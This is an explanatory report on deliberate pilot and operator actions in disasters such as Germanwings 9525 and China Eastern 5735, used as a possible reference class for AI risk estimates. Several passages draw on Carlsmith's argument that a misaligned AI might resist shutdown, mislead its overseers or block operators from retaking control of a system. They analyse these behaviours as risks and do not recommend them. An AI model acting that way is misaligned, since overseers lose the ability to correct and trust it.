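# Deliberate Operator Actions in Aviation and Industrial Disasters, and What They Suggest About AI Risk

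## What counts as a deliberate operator action?

A deliberate operator action is a knowing breach of the rules by someone with authority to control a hazardous system, such as an airline pilot or a control room worker at a power plant. Most people who commit such breaches want to get a job done and expect no harm. For example, the night crew at the Chernobyl nuclear plant disabled safety systems in April 1986 in the hope of finishing an electrical test. A very small number intend harm, like the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525, who crashed the aircraft on purpose in March 2015.

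This record is of interest to people who try to estimate the risk from artificial intelligence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the study of catastrophic AI risk as a field with deep uncertainty and little precedent. With no AI catastrophes to count, researchers can use the frequency of disasters with older technologies as a first guess.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the example of an insurer who estimates a new driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers. Those drivers are the reference class, meaning the set of past cases that supplies the estimate. Their accident frequency is the base rate, which is how often an event has happened per unit of exposure, such as a driver, a flight or a plant-year. The prior is the insurer's starting estimate, before learning anything specific about the new driver. A string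 of speeding fines would then push the estimate up.

Estimates of AI risk depend almost entirely on which cases count as similar, a choice that is rarely disputed for drivers. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) tries several reference classes for AI that outperforms humans across the board, including defective products, earlier inventions that had looked threatening, and the arrival of newly intelligent species. The resulting priors for human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt reasons that many technologies have appeared and none has caused a catastrophe as he defines it, so the arrival of another cannot alone raise the estimate far above the base rate. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects this approach on the ground that AI catastrophe has no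 reference class.

A common objection to drawing lessons about AI risk from accidents is that the causes differ. The worry about AI is largely about misaligned AI, a system whose behaviour serves aims that its developers or users did not intend. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts such a system with a plane crash or a reactor meltdown, where the damage is passive. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not resist cleanup, whereas a capable system with the wrong objectives might work against the people trying to contain it. Freitas-Groff lists much the same point as a reason to distrust one of his own reference classes.

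The objection is a good one against a reference class of burst pipes and metal fatigue, but some disasters were caused by an agent who understood the system and was trusted to operate it. To judge whether those cases can yield a usable number for AI, we first need to separate the operators who meant harm from the much larger group who only broke rules.

### Slips, mistakes and violations

The standard tools for that separation come from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* he sorts errors by what the person intended. Slips and lapses are errors in which the action did not go as planned, such as a physician writing 5 milligrams on a prescription instead of 0.5 (a slip) or a nurse forgetting the time and delivering a dose late (a lapse). A mistake is an error in which the action went as planned but the plan could not reach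 its goal. Reason's example is a junior doctor who gives a kidney patient the normal dose of an antibiotic because he does not know that such patients need a different one.

Chernobyl convinced Reason that he needed another category, violations. The operators made at least one serious slip, letting the reactor's power fall too low, but they also departed from operating procedures on purpose. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, he describes violations as usually "deliberate but non-malevolent" departures from safety rules. The person intends to break the rule but not to cause the bad outcome that occasionally follows. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, makes the same distinction between unintended actions and deliberate deviations from a rule.

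Violations differ in what drives them:

- **Routine violations** are cut corners that have become habit. Reason compares them to the muddy tracks that walkers wear across a park when the paved path takes the long way round.
- **Optimising violations** serve some personal goal beside the task, often excitement. A bored ship's officer may pass closer to another vessel than the rules allow in order to show off his handling.
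- **Situational violations** happen when the job cannot be done within the rules.
- **Exceptional violations** belong to rare or unfamiliar circumstances. Reason describes a pipeline inspector who sees a colleague collapse from poisonous gas in a pit and jumps in to help, against all his training, only to collapse as well.

The rules themselves help to produce the situational type. After each accident somebody adds a prohibition, so the range of permitted actions shrinks over the years while the work stays the same. British Rail forbade its shunters to stand between wagons while an engine was pushing them together. But on some wagons the coupling was too short to fasten except at the moment of contact, when the buffers were squeezed. So shunters stood between the wagons anyway, and some were killed every year.

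Breaking a rule can also be the right thing to do. When the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, the emergency procedure required the crew to muster in the accommodation block, which lay in the path of a later fireball. Most of those who complied died. The survivors included divers who ignored the instruction and climbed down towards the sea.

Reason treats sabotage as a separate category, which he calls malicious circumvention and which ranges from teenage vandalism to terrorism. He says it is mostly outside the scope of his book, though hazardous industries cannot entirely discount it. *Human factors*, by the Australian offshore regulator NOPSEMA, explicitly counts a violation with unforeseen bad results as human error, because something went wrong from the operator's point of view, but excludes sabotage because the saboteur wanted the damage. This distinction is sensible for a safety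 manager, but it makes the research on human error much more useful for understanding the Chernobyl crew than the Germanwings co-pilot.

### Two questions about intention

Most of the detail is unnecessary for sorting disasters. The Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide for airlines and air traffic services on handling unsafe acts, reproduces a decision tree by Reason whose first two questions are whether the operator intended the actions and whether the operator intended the consequences. If both answers are yes, the case falls under sabotage, malevolent damage and suicide. All other cases go on to further questions about drugs, procedures and training.

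The junior doctor in Reason's example intended to give that dose, but he did not intend to depart from correct practice, because he did not know he was doing so. Massaiu (2006), in *Human error and models of behaviour*, traces much of the confusion in this literature to the word "intention", which can mean a goal, a plan for reaching it, or a state of mind of which the person is fully aware. In the grid below, the question about the act is therefore whether the operator knew that it broke a rule and did it anyway. The question about harm covers the goal and anything the plan needs to reach it. The examples in the grid are invented.

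| | Operator did not intend harm | Operator intended harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator did not intend the departure** | **Error.** A technician reaches for one valve and closes its neighbour. | **Nearly empty; counts as error.** A worker who plans to wreck a pump next week knocks a switch today and wrecks it by accident. |
| **Operator intended the departure** | **Violation.** A technician silences an alarm that keeps interrupting a test, so as to finish before the end of the shift. | **Sabotage.** A worker with a grievance ruins a batch of product to cost the company money. |

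Deliberate operator actions fill the bottom row. Its two cells differ in whether the plan depended on the harm, and the usual test is whether the plan would have failed if no harm had followed. The technician with the alarm would have been glad for the test to end without harm, while the worker with the grievance would have had to try again. The test also works when the harm is only a means. A pilot who crashes an aircraft in order to die may feel nothing against the passengers, but the plan requires destroying the aircraft, so the crash is sabotage in the sense used here.

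### Why the question about harm matters for AI

Some accidents come from agents pursuing aims. The Chernobyl operators, for example, overrode safeguards to achieve theirs. The objection to accident statistics is therefore false when put loosely, as the claim that accidents do not come from such agents. But the operators' aim was an ordinary one, and the explosion kept them from achieving it. James Reason is confident that they would not have acted as they did had they believed that disaster would follow.

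Crews who violate a procedure without intending harm lose most of their motive once they learn that the shortcut can kill them, or once they have a procedure that gets the job done. Learning that an act is dangerous doesn't deter a saboteur, because it confirms that the act will work.

Carlsmith is concerned with the latter sort of behaviour. He describes misaligned behaviour as competent but unintended by the designers, more like an employee stealing from the company than one giving a bad presentation. He argues that power is useful for almost any objective, so a capable system that plans ahead with the wrong objective would by default have reason to avoid shutdown, acquire resources or mislead its overseers. He treats this as an empirical hypothesis and allows that a system might pursue a bad objective without ever considering such steps.

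Not all misaligned behaviour would resemble sabotage. One of Carlsmith's examples is a system in charge of an electrical grid which, in certain storms, sends power only to town A when its designers wanted it to supply town B as well. The blackout in town B may be serious, but the system's plan does not depend on it and would work equally well if town B had its own generators. If the system also blocked its operators' attempts to take back control of the grid, its plan would depend on their failure. Their loss of control would then be a means to the system's goal, and the closest human parallel would be an insider who turns on the organisation.

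The parallel is loose when it comes to motive, because Carlsmith's argument rests on the usefulness of power and not on grievance or despair. It is also unclear whether an AI system intends anything. Massaiu's work on human error partly addresses this doubt. He points out that investigators can infer a person's goals from outward evidence, without relying on the person's own account. They can do the same with a machine, whatever they think about its inner life.

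### Hard cases

Recklessness lies on the border between violation and sabotage. The Global Aviation Information Network, drawing on the safety consultant David Marx, defines it as conscious disregard of an obvious risk. Reason's *Achieving a safe culture* describes three technicians who each miss a crack in an aircraft's fuselage. The first used a work stand and bright lights, as company policy required, but was unlucky. The second didn't bother with them and walked underneath with a flashlight. The third also used a flashlight, but only because the stand was broken, there were no strong lights and the aircraft was about to leave. None of them wanted to miss the crack, but the second knowingly made it more likely that he would.

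By the check above, a reckless operator commits a violation, because the plan succeeds if the gamble works. But Massaiu puts sabotage in a category of malevolent and irresponsible intentions whose bad outcome is certain or merely likely, and that category could also include the worst gambles. Marx gives the example of a technician who tows an aircraft through a crowded gate area with nobody watching the wing tips. He is arguably reckless even if no rule requires watchers, so a scheme based on rule-breaking would miss him.

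Psychosis can make it hard to decide whether a pilot intended harm. A pilot in a psychotic episode might deliberately put an aircraft into a dive while sincerely believing that it cannot crash, and so not intend the harm. Another might intend the crash for reasons that make sense only within a delusion. This would belong with sabotage even if a court held the pilot not responsible, because intention and blame are separate findings. Reason's tree is little help because its box for a medical condition only separates people who took a drug for a medical reason from people who took it for recreation. If the pilot dies in the crash, nobody can ask what they intended. Anthony (2016), in *The Rogue Pilot Phenomenon*, notes that such investigations lead into the private lives of the crew, which accident investigators do not normally examine.

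When an operator follows orders, we have to ask whose intention counts. At Chernobyl, the test plan called for the crew to disconnect the emergency core cooling system. An operator who carries out such a plan may know that it departs from normal safety rules. The act is then a violation, but one that the organisation has built into the job, and Reason's tree has a category for such system-induced violations. If a manager secretly wants the plant to fail and gives an innocent-looking instruction, the manager is the saboteur, even though the operator carries out the act. Discussions of AI draw a similar distinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reserves "misuse" for cases in which people deliberately cause harm with an AI system, and "misalignment" for cases in which the system knowingly acts against its developers' intent.

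### Operators and outsiders

Aviation law uses the broad term "unlawful interference" for acts that endanger civil aviation, such as hijacking and sabotage. Much of what it covers is outside the scope of this report, including hijackers who take control by force and bombers who don't need control. Defences against these attacks mostly work by keeping dangerous people and objects away from the aircraft, but an operator is already inside, with the training and authority the job requires.

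Operators are one kind of insider, a wider term for anyone who can do harm through access granted for work. A cleaner with a pass to the reactor hall is an insider but not an operator. The distinction matters for any comparison with AI because the harm a cleaner can do depends mostly on which doors the pass opens, whereas an operator can do harm through the controls they are employed to use.

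## What happened on Germanwings flight 9525?

On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 deliberately flew an Airbus A320 into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Germanwings was a subsidiary of Lufthansa. The main source on the crash is the *Final Report* (2016) by the BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents. The report is meant to improve safety and does not assign blame or liability.

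### The flight

The aircraft left Barcelona for Düsseldorf at 10:00 local time with 144 passengers, four cabin crew and two pilots. The flight recorders showed no fault that could have contributed to the crash. The captain was 34 and had 6,763 flying hours, while the co-pilot was 27 and had 919. Instructors and examiners had rated both men above standard.

At 10:30, shortly after the aircraft levelled off at 38,000 feet, the captain handed the radio to the co-pilot and went into the cabin. Less than 30 seconds after the cockpit door closed, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend. The descent lasted about ten minutes, and the autopilot stayed on throughout.

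Civilian controllers in Marseille called the aircraft eleven times on three frequencies. Military controllers tried three times and the crew of another aircraft once, but nobody answered. Four minutes after the captain had left, someone used the keypad outside the cockpit to ask for entry. Four calls on the cabin interphone followed, then knocking, a muffled voice asking for the door to be opened, and violent blows on the door. The aircraft hit the ground at 10:41 and everyone on board died immediately.

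The co-pilot was conscious during the descent. He changed the speed setting several times, and the voice recorder picked up his breathing until seconds before the impact. What he did about the cockpit door is less clear. It stays locked unless a pilot opens it. Cabin crew have an emergency code in case both pilots are incapacitated, but a conscious pilot can refuse it. The BEA thinks the single keypad request was most probably a routine one, and it could not identify the sound of the lock switch on the recording. The co-pilot may have actively blocked the door or just ignored the people outside.

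The same crew had flown from Düsseldorf to Barcelona earlier that morning, and the captain left the cockpit on that flight too, for about four and a half minutes. While alone, the co-pilot repeatedly set the autopilot's target altitude to the lowest value it accepts, the setting he would use again two hours later. The aircraft was already descending on the controllers' instructions, in a mode in which these changes did not affect its path. He set the target back to an unremarkable altitude two seconds before the captain asked to come back in. The aircraft was transmitting the selected altitude to the ground, but French controllers' screens did not yet display it.

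The final report says only that these actions "may be interpreted as a rehearsal for suicide". The agency's four-page summary, *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone*, states as fact that he had practised the settings. The report's wording fits the data better, because a flight recorder stores settings, not the reasons for them. Still, a slip is unlikely to recur several times in one short absence and again on the next flight, so the episode is good evidence of planning.

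### The medical history

Airline pilots need a class 1 medical certificate, which at the co-pilot's age had to be renewed every year. He received his first in April 2008. That August he fell into a severe depression with suicidal thoughts, and in November he broke off the flight training he had begun two months earlier. Lufthansa's aeromedical centre held back his certificate in April 2009 and refused to renew it in mid-July. At the end of July, the centre issued a new certificate after his own psychiatrist had declared him healthy and a psychiatrist working for the centre had agreed. It carried a waiver that would become invalid if the depression returned.

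The BEA has reservations about that decision. The co-pilot had only just stopped taking antidepressants, which left little time to see whether his recovery would last. German rules also let the centre decide alone, whereas under the European rules that later replaced them, the case would have gone to the Luftfahrt-Bundesamt (LBA), the German aviation authority. Referral might not have changed the outcome, since the American authority reviewed his psychiatric history in 2010 and granted him a certificate, though of a lower class.

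The waiver did not require regular psychiatric assessments or more frequent examinations. Doctors at the centre knew about the waiver and kept renewing the certificate until July 2014, judging his mental state from his conversation and behaviour. They may not have missed anything, because the new symptoms appeared only in December, about five months after the last examination.

That month he complained of poor sleep and failing eyesight. Several eye specialists found no physical cause. In February 2015 a physician diagnosed an anxiety disorder and a psychosomatic disorder, and in March the same physician suspected psychosis. A psychiatrist prescribed antidepressants and sleeping medication. Some of his doctors signed him off work, but he did not pass on all the certificates. The table compares the medical record with what the airline knew.

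| Date in 2015 | What his doctors did | What Germanwings knew |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | One physician signed him off for 8 days; another referred him to a psychotherapist and a psychiatrist | Nothing |
| 22 February | Signed him off for 3 days | Sick leave from 22 to 24 February |
| 9 March | Signed him off, end date unknown | Nothing |
| 10 March | Suspected psychosis and referred him for psychiatric hospital treatment | Nothing |
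| 12 March | Signed him off for 19 days | Nothing |
| 18 March | Signed him off for 5 days | Sick leave from 16 to 22 March |

The certificate of 12 March covered the day of the crash. But as far as the airline knew, the pilot had been ill for a week and had returned to work on 23 March. He had flown on 35 days since the start of December, and none of the pilots who flew with him reported any concern. Crews at a large airline change often, so two pilots may fly together only a few times and have little chance of noticing a gradual change in each other.

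Nobody has established exactly what illness the co-pilot had. His relatives and private physicians used their right to refuse interviews. Most of the experts the BEA consulted thought the records were consistent with a psychotic depressive episode, though they could not rule out other conditions.

### Why his doctors did not report him

A German doctor who unlawfully discloses a patient's secret faces up to a year in prison or a fine. The criminal code allows people to break a rule to avert an imminent danger if there is no other way to avert it and the interest they protect clearly outweighs the one they harm. That exception could in theory have covered a report to the LBA. But the code does not specify whether a pilot with symptoms of psychosis is an imminent danger, so doctors bear the risk of guessing wrong. The BEA surveyed practice in several countries and found that such vagueness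 makes doctors wait until the threat is obvious.

The co-pilot's doctors probably knew he was a pilot. They urged him to seek further help and signed him off work, and the BEA supposes that they expected him to stay at home. The doctors did not give interviews, so the BEA is inferring their reasoning, but the inference is plausible because a sick note would keep most patients away from work.

Canada, Israel and Norway require doctors to report a pilot whose condition threatens public safety, even without the patient's consent. The objection is that patients confide in doctors because doctors keep secrets, and a pilot who expects to be reported may avoid treatment. The BEA accepts this concern and recommends clear reporting rules only alongside measures to make losing a licence less damaging for pilots.

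German privacy rules limited what even the aviation authority, the LBA, could learn about pilots' health. Its medical department received examination reports without names, its licensing department received certificates with names, and the two were not allowed to compare them. European inspectors had found in July 2014 that data protection law was interfering with the LBA's supervision of medical examiners.

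### Why the co-pilot had reason to hide his illness

The rules relied on pilots to report themselves. A pilot who became unfit between examinations, or who began taking medication regularly, had to consult an aeromedical examiner, and an unfit pilot had to stop flying. The co-pilot did not consult an examiner and kept flying. Prosecutors also found evidence that he had hidden his illness from his employer, according to Gulf Times' *Doctor urged psychiatric hospital for Germanwings pilot before crash*.

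Reporting his illness could have ended the co-pilot's career and left him with little financial protection. He had paid €60,000 towards his training, about €41,000 of it borrowed. If he had become permanently unfit to fly, the company's insurance would have made a single payment of €58,799, which roughly matched what he had paid for training but would not have replaced his salary. Fuller benefits required ten years of service and a minimum age of 35. Most Lufthansa group pilots bought extra cover, but he wrote in December 2014 that the waiver on his medical certificate, which was there because of his earlier depression, was making this difficult.

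The BEA adds that the co-pilot stood to lose a profession he had worked towards for years, and that his illness had probably impaired his judgement. Such impairment is a problem for any system of self-reporting, because people have to assess their own fitness using judgement that may be failing. He still knew something was wrong, since he kept consulting doctors and wrote to his psychiatrist about taking additional medication.

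His position somewhat resembles that of the misaligned AI system in Carlsmith's argument, which has reason to mislead its overseers if honesty would lead to its removal. But pilots also hide illness for ordinary reasons. Between 1992 and 1997, an American medical advice service for pilots took calls from 1,200 pilots who had been diagnosed with depression and advised by a doctor to take antidepressants. About 60% said they would refuse the medication and keep flying. Another 15% intended to take it and fly without telling the authorities, and only 25% planned to go on sick leave. Pilots who phone an advice line are not a random sample, but these responses suggest that pilots with such a diagnosis commonly concealed it.

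A pilot who knowingly flies while unfit commits a violation, as defined earlier, but nothing suggests that those callers wanted to harm anyone. Concealed depression is therefore a poor indicator of sabotage and a better one of what pilots expect to happen if they tell the truth. The French electricity company EDF moves nuclear workers who become medically unfit to another post at the same salary, and its doctors told the BEA that staff felt free to report illness.

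### What the BEA concluded

The BEA attributes the crash to the "deliberate and planned action of the co-pilot", who had decided to take his own life. In this report's terms, his action was sabotage, even if psychosis reduced his responsibility.

The statement of causes also covers the medical system. Certification, and self-reporting in particular, did not keep a pilot with psychotic symptoms out of the cockpit. Three factors may have contributed:

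- his probable fear of losing his ability to fly professionally
- his lack of insurance against the loss of income
- the lack of clear German guidelines on when public safety outweighs medical confidentiality

The BEA concludes that neither the co-pilot's employer nor the authorities could have acted to stop him that day, because neither he nor any doctor, colleague or relative had told them he was ill. This conclusion concerns only what those organisations knew in March 2015, so it is still possible to criticise the waiver and the rules that kept them uninformed.

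Some of the victims' relatives have taken that criticism to court, arguing that the LBA neglected its duties, as n-tv's *Enttäuschung zum Prozessauftakt um Germanwings-Katastrophe* (2026) reports. In October 2026 the regional court in Braunschweig dismissed 30 relatives' claim for damages from the federal government. The relatives were considering an appeal, according to *Germanwings-Hinterbliebene scheitern mit Klage gegen Bund und prüfen Berufung* (2026).

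### Safeguards that assumed a cooperative pilot

Flight 9525 had a working aircraft and a competent co-pilot whose certificate had not expired. The records lacked information about his health, which was scattered among several doctors. There is no sign that any of them knew he planned to crash, but his illness alone was enough to ground him.

Once he was in the air, the main protection was the other pilot. Aviation medicine expresses this protection in the "1% rule", under which some European countries let a pilot keep flying if the risk of sudden incapacitation is no more than 1% a year. The calculation starts from a target of one fatal accident from this cause per billion flying hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. It then relaxes the target in two steps:

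1. Only about a tenth of a flight is critical, so incapacitation can be ten times as frequent as the accidents it causes: 10⁻⁹ × 10 = 10⁻⁸ per hour.
2. The second pilot fails to take over at most one time in a hundred, which allows another factor of 100: 10⁻⁸ × 100 = 10⁻⁶ per hour.

A year has roughly 10⁴ hours, so the result is 10⁻², or 1% a year.

The factor of 100 is sound for a heart attack, but it assumes that a second pilot is in the cockpit and that the first is not working against him. Neither was true on flight 9525. The BEA therefore argues that the acceptable risk of missing a disorder that could lead a pilot to deliberately endanger the aircraft should be at least a hundred times lower, at 0.01% a year. It concedes that this target may be unachievable, because the specialists it consulted think the onset of sudden psychosis cannot be predicted, and a patient who wants to seem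 well can often deceive an examiner.

The design of the cockpit door relied on a similar assumption. Regulators had required reinforced doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to protect pilots from hijackers. They had considered that a crew might pass out, which is why an emergency code exists, but they had not fully considered a threat from inside the cockpit. On flight 9525, the captain could not get back to the controls because the door withstood the blows against it.

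## How do investigators decide that a crash was deliberate?

The investigators of the Germanwings crash had two readable recorders, an aircraft with no relevant fault, signs of a rehearsal and a long medical history. Few other inquiries have had so much evidence, and investigators usually have to infer intent from an incomplete record. They ask whether a person or a fault moved the controls, which person it was, and what that person was trying to achieve. Investigators can sometimes prove from the data that a pilot moved a control but not why, so official findings differ considerably in how firmly they attribute intent.

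### Flight data and who was in the cockpit

The flight data recorder stores the positions of switches and controls along with the aircraft's speed, height and attitude. One odd movement is weak evidence of intent, because a hand can slip or a sensor can fail. Several separate actions that all have the same effect on the aircraft are much harder to explain as slips or faults.

LAM Mozambique flight 470, an Embraer 190, crashed in Namibia on 29 November 2013, killing all 33 people on board. Someone had reset the autopilot's target altitude three times, finally to below ground level, and had controlled the speed during the descent. Within weeks, the head of Mozambique's civil aviation authority announced that the flight recorders showed a clear intention to crash. Namibia's investigators found no mechanical fault, and in 2016 they attributed the crash to inputs by a person "believed to be the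 captain", who was alone in the cockpit after the co-pilot left for the lavatory.

The wording is careful because a flight data recorder logs the position of a control but not who moved it. This hardly mattered on the LAM flight, because the voice recorder picked up someone pounding on the cockpit door, as one also did on Germanwings 9525. In both cases, investigators could be firm partly because only one person was at the controls.

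### Could the control have moved by accident?

Manufacturers design some controls so that brushing against them won't move them. On the Boeing 737, a pilot must pull each engine's fuel switch up before moving it from run to cutoff, as Malay Mail's *US report says fuel supply cut before 2022 China Eastern crash* (2026) explains. This design makes a stray elbow a very unlikely cause, but it doesn't exclude error. Pilots cut the fuel with these switches after every flight, so they may make the same movement out of habit at the wrong moment. A pilot may also shut down an engine on purpose for a mistaken reason, such as misjudging which of the two has failed. Fear of Landing's *Fuel Switches in the Cutoff Position on China Eastern flight 5735*, a post on an aviation accident blog, counts four recent accidents in which a pilot cutting off the fuel was a factor, and regards two of them as clearly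 inadvertent.

A pilot's actions in the seconds after moving a control are often better evidence of intent than the movement itself. A crew that cuts the fuel by accident would normally restore it and try to keep the aircraft flying. If the next inputs push the nose down instead, an accidental cutoff becomes much less plausible.

### EgyptAir 990 and the mechanical alternative

Before blaming a person, investigators list faults that could have produced the recorded movements and test them on components, in simulators and by calculation. They rule out any fault that can't reproduce the whole record, including the timing. The method's weakness is that it can only eliminate faults somebody has thought of.

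The best-known dispute of this sort concerns EgyptAir flight 990, a Boeing 767 that crashed into the Atlantic off Massachusetts on 31 October 1999 with 217 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit, and the relief first officer was at the controls. The autopilot disconnected, the thrust went to idle, and the elevators (the tail surfaces that control pitch) moved to lower the nose. The captain came back during the dive and asked what was happening. The two elevators normally move together, but one then moved towards nose-up and the other towards nose-down. The engine fuel switches went to cutoff, and the captain told the first officer to pull with him.

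The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) tested several failures of the elevator system. None matched the recorded movements, and pilots could recover from them in simulators. The NTSB took the split elevators as a sign that one pilot was pulling on the controls while the other pushed. In 2002 it concluded that the probable cause was the relief first officer's control inputs, but it did not determine the reason for them.

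Egypt's civil aviation authority rejected that conclusion and argued that the relief first officer had not dived the aircraft deliberately. It cited damage in the right elevator's linkage as evidence of a mechanical failure. The NTSB thought the impact had caused the damage.

Pilot suicide is extremely rare, but so is the combination of events in Egypt's account. That account requires more than one failure in the same part of the control system, and it also has to explain the idle thrust and the fuel cutoff. Since both accounts have a low prior, they should be judged by how well they predict the record, and the American account predicts it better. The NTSB has strong evidence about who moved the controls, but weaker evidence about why.

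The voice recorder picked up the relief first officer repeating an Arabic phrase in the minute or so before the dive and during it. The NTSB translated the phrase as "I rely on God". Some American commentators took it for a last prayer, while Egyptians objected that people say it when starting everyday tasks and when in trouble. He could have said it while crashing the plane deliberately or while responding to an emergency, so it does little to show why the plane dived. The captain's questions are more useful because they show that he was outside the cockpit when the dive began and did not understand what was happening.

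Later accounts tend to omit the NTSB's reservation. In an Associated Press story carried by the San Mateo Daily Journal, former NTSB investigator Jeff Guzzetti said the co-pilot is believed to have deliberately sent the aircraft into the ocean. Many specialists believe this, but the NTSB did not officially conclude it.

### SilkAir 185 and the missing minutes

SilkAir flight 185, a Boeing 737 flying from Jakarta to Singapore, dived from cruising height into a river in Sumatra on 19 December 1997, killing all 104 people on board. The voice recorder stopped several minutes before the data recorder, and both stopped before the dive began. A pilot can stop a recorder by pulling a circuit breaker, but an electrical fault can stop one too.

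Indonesia's investigators reported in 2000 that they could not determine the cause. The NTSB, which took part because the aircraft was American-made, had sent them a very different analysis. It argued that a pilot's sustained nose-down inputs, not a mechanical failure, explained the flight path, and that someone had probably disconnected the voice recorder. It also thought that a pilot could have recovered from the dive but that nobody had tried.

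A mechanical cause for the SilkAir crash was worth considering, because the NTSB itself had linked two earlier 737 crashes in the United States to a rudder control valve that could jam and drive the rudder the wrong way. In 2004 a Los Angeles jury blamed a defect in that part for the crash and awarded damages to three victims' families. But a civil jury decides between two sides' arguments and does not conduct its own investigation.

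The NTSB's reading of the SilkAir 185 crash is plausible, but it depends heavily on control inputs that someone would have had to make after the recordings ended. The NTSB inferred those inputs from radar positions and simulations, whereas for EgyptAir 990 it could read them from the flight data recorder. Indonesia's verdict on SilkAir 185 is therefore easier to defend than Egypt's on EgyptAir 990, even if the NTSB was right about both flights.

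### What a life history can prove

Investigators also look at money, family, health and recent behaviour. When the pilot is dead, they may commission a psychological autopsy, which reconstructs someone's state of mind from records and interviews. This is the only evidence that bears directly on motive, but it is also the easiest to read too much into. Illness, debt and divorce are common, and almost nobody with those troubles deliberately crashes an aircraft. People also look harder at a pilot's life once they suspect the pilot, and they would find some trouble in most lives if they looked that hard. The Namibian investigators noted serious family troubles in the LAM captain's recent past, but the recorder data would have supported their finding without them. A history without such troubles does little to show that a crash wasn't deliberate. Singapore's police found no motive for a deliberate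 crash among the SilkAir crew, which weakens the American view that the crash was deliberate but cannot refute it.

The case of Malaysia Airlines flight 370 shows how little a pilot's personal history can establish about intent on its own. The Boeing 777 disappeared on 8 March 2014 between Kuala Lumpur and Beijing with 239 people on board. Radar and satellite signals indicate that it turned back, crossed the Malay Peninsula and flew on for hours to the southern Indian Ocean. Malaysian police recovered data points from the captain's home flight simulator, dating from some weeks earlier, that could be joined into a route towards that ocean. This resembles the apparent rehearsal by the Germanwings co-pilot, except that his took place in a real cockpit on the day of the crash. The police found only ordinary game use in the simulator data.

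When Malaysia's safety investigators reported on the disappearance of Flight MH370 in July 2018, they had neither the recorders nor the main wreckage. They thought someone had probably turned the aircraft back manually, but they could not determine why it disappeared and did not rule out interference by a third party. The case remains unresolved, and of all the "undetermined" findings, this one is the easiest to accept at face value.

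### China Eastern 5735

China Eastern Airlines flight 5735, a Boeing 737-800, crashed into a hillside in southern China on 21 March 2022, killing all 132 people on board. The best public evidence comes from a report on the plane's flight recorders, which the NTSB finished in July 2022 but did not publish until 2026. A Chinese citizen requested the records that January under the US Freedom of Information Act. The agency sent them on 29 April and posted the recorder report in its public reading room on 1 May.

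The aircraft was cruising at 29,000 feet when both fuel switches moved from run to cutoff. Fliegerfaust's *China Eastern MU5735*, an article on another aviation blog, puts the two movements within about a second of each other. The engines ran down and the autopilot disconnected. Both control columns then moved forward, and the elevators stayed nose-down. The control wheels, which bank the aircraft, swung widely back and forth while the aircraft rolled through at least one full turn.

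The NTSB's text covers the switches, the engines and the recorder, and gives no probable cause. Fear of Landing points out that the nose-down inputs appear only in the data plots. The description of a column pushed "violently" forward, which Fliegerfaust attributes to the NTSB, is therefore better treated as someone's interpretation.

The data end about 23 seconds after the cutoff, with the aircraft at about 26,000 feet. This recorder runs on power from the engine-driven generators and has no battery, so whoever shut down the engines also stopped it. Position signals show the aircraft descending to about 7,400 feet, climbing to 8,600 and then entering its final descent. The short climb may have been an attempt to recover. It could also have been aerodynamic, because an aircraft trimmed for cruise tends to pitch up at very high speed.

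The evidence that someone cut the fuel on purpose is strong. Chen and Broderick, in *NTSB Documents Shed Light On China Eastern Crash*, report that the American analysis identified no technical fault that would explain the crash. Neil Campbell, a former Australian investigator quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fatal 2022 China Plane Crash Points to Midflight Fuel Cutoff* (2026), thought the actions looked like a "deliberate event", because pilots have no reason to switch off both engines in cruise. The nose-down inputs that followed within seconds make a slip very unlikely.

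The flight data cover only those 23 seconds, when the aircraft was diving and rolling, so someone may have tried to restart the engines later in the descent, which lasted about three minutes. This possibility weakens a popular argument that the fuel was cut deliberately. David Soucie, an analyst quoted by Regan in *Flight data bolsters claim China Eastern plane was deliberately crashed in 2022*, reasoned that pilots who had cut the fuel in error would have switched it back on, and that nobody did.

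Specialists also disagree about whether there was a struggle. In *Data suggest struggle in cockpit before deadly China Eastern plane crash* (2026), a New York Times story republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, Guzzetti argued that a pilot who wants to roll an aircraft turns the wheel smoothly, so the back-and-forth movement suggested two people working against each other. John Cox, a safety consultant and retired airline pilot, agreed that it suggested a struggle but did not find the evidence conclusive. Tony Stanton, an Australian consultant quoted by Regan, warned that control movements in such an extreme dive must be interpreted alongside the cockpit audio. The two wheels move in unison, so the data cannot show whether two pilots were fighting over the controls or one pilot was making confused corrections.

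The data also don't show who cut the fuel. Three pilots were assigned to the cockpit, and in 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that American officials had not ruled out an intruder. If a passenger forced their way in and cut the fuel, the crash would still be unlawful interference but not a deliberate operator action. People on Chinese social media and some news outlets have offered theories about particular crew members, but no official finding supports these theories.

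The cockpit voice recording could probably resolve much of this. The recorder had a battery, so it could keep running after the engines stopped. Engineers recovered all four audio channels in excellent quality, but the NTSB gave the files to the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) and kept no copy.

The CAAC has not published a final report. In March 2023 it called the accident "very complicated and extremely rare", and a year later it said it had found no problem with the crew's qualifications, the maintenance, the weather or the cargo. It published no update in 2025 or 2026, and in May 2025 it refused a citizen's request for information, citing national security and social stability. It had earlier denied that the crash was intentional.

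This silence is weaker evidence than the flight data, because international standards set a target of about a year for the final report and many countries miss it even for ordinary accidents. Fliegerfaust cites an airline industry figure that only 63% of reports on investigations from 2019 to 2023 met the states' obligations.

### Air India 171

Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787 bound for London, crashed 35 seconds after take-off from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) published a preliminary report a month later.

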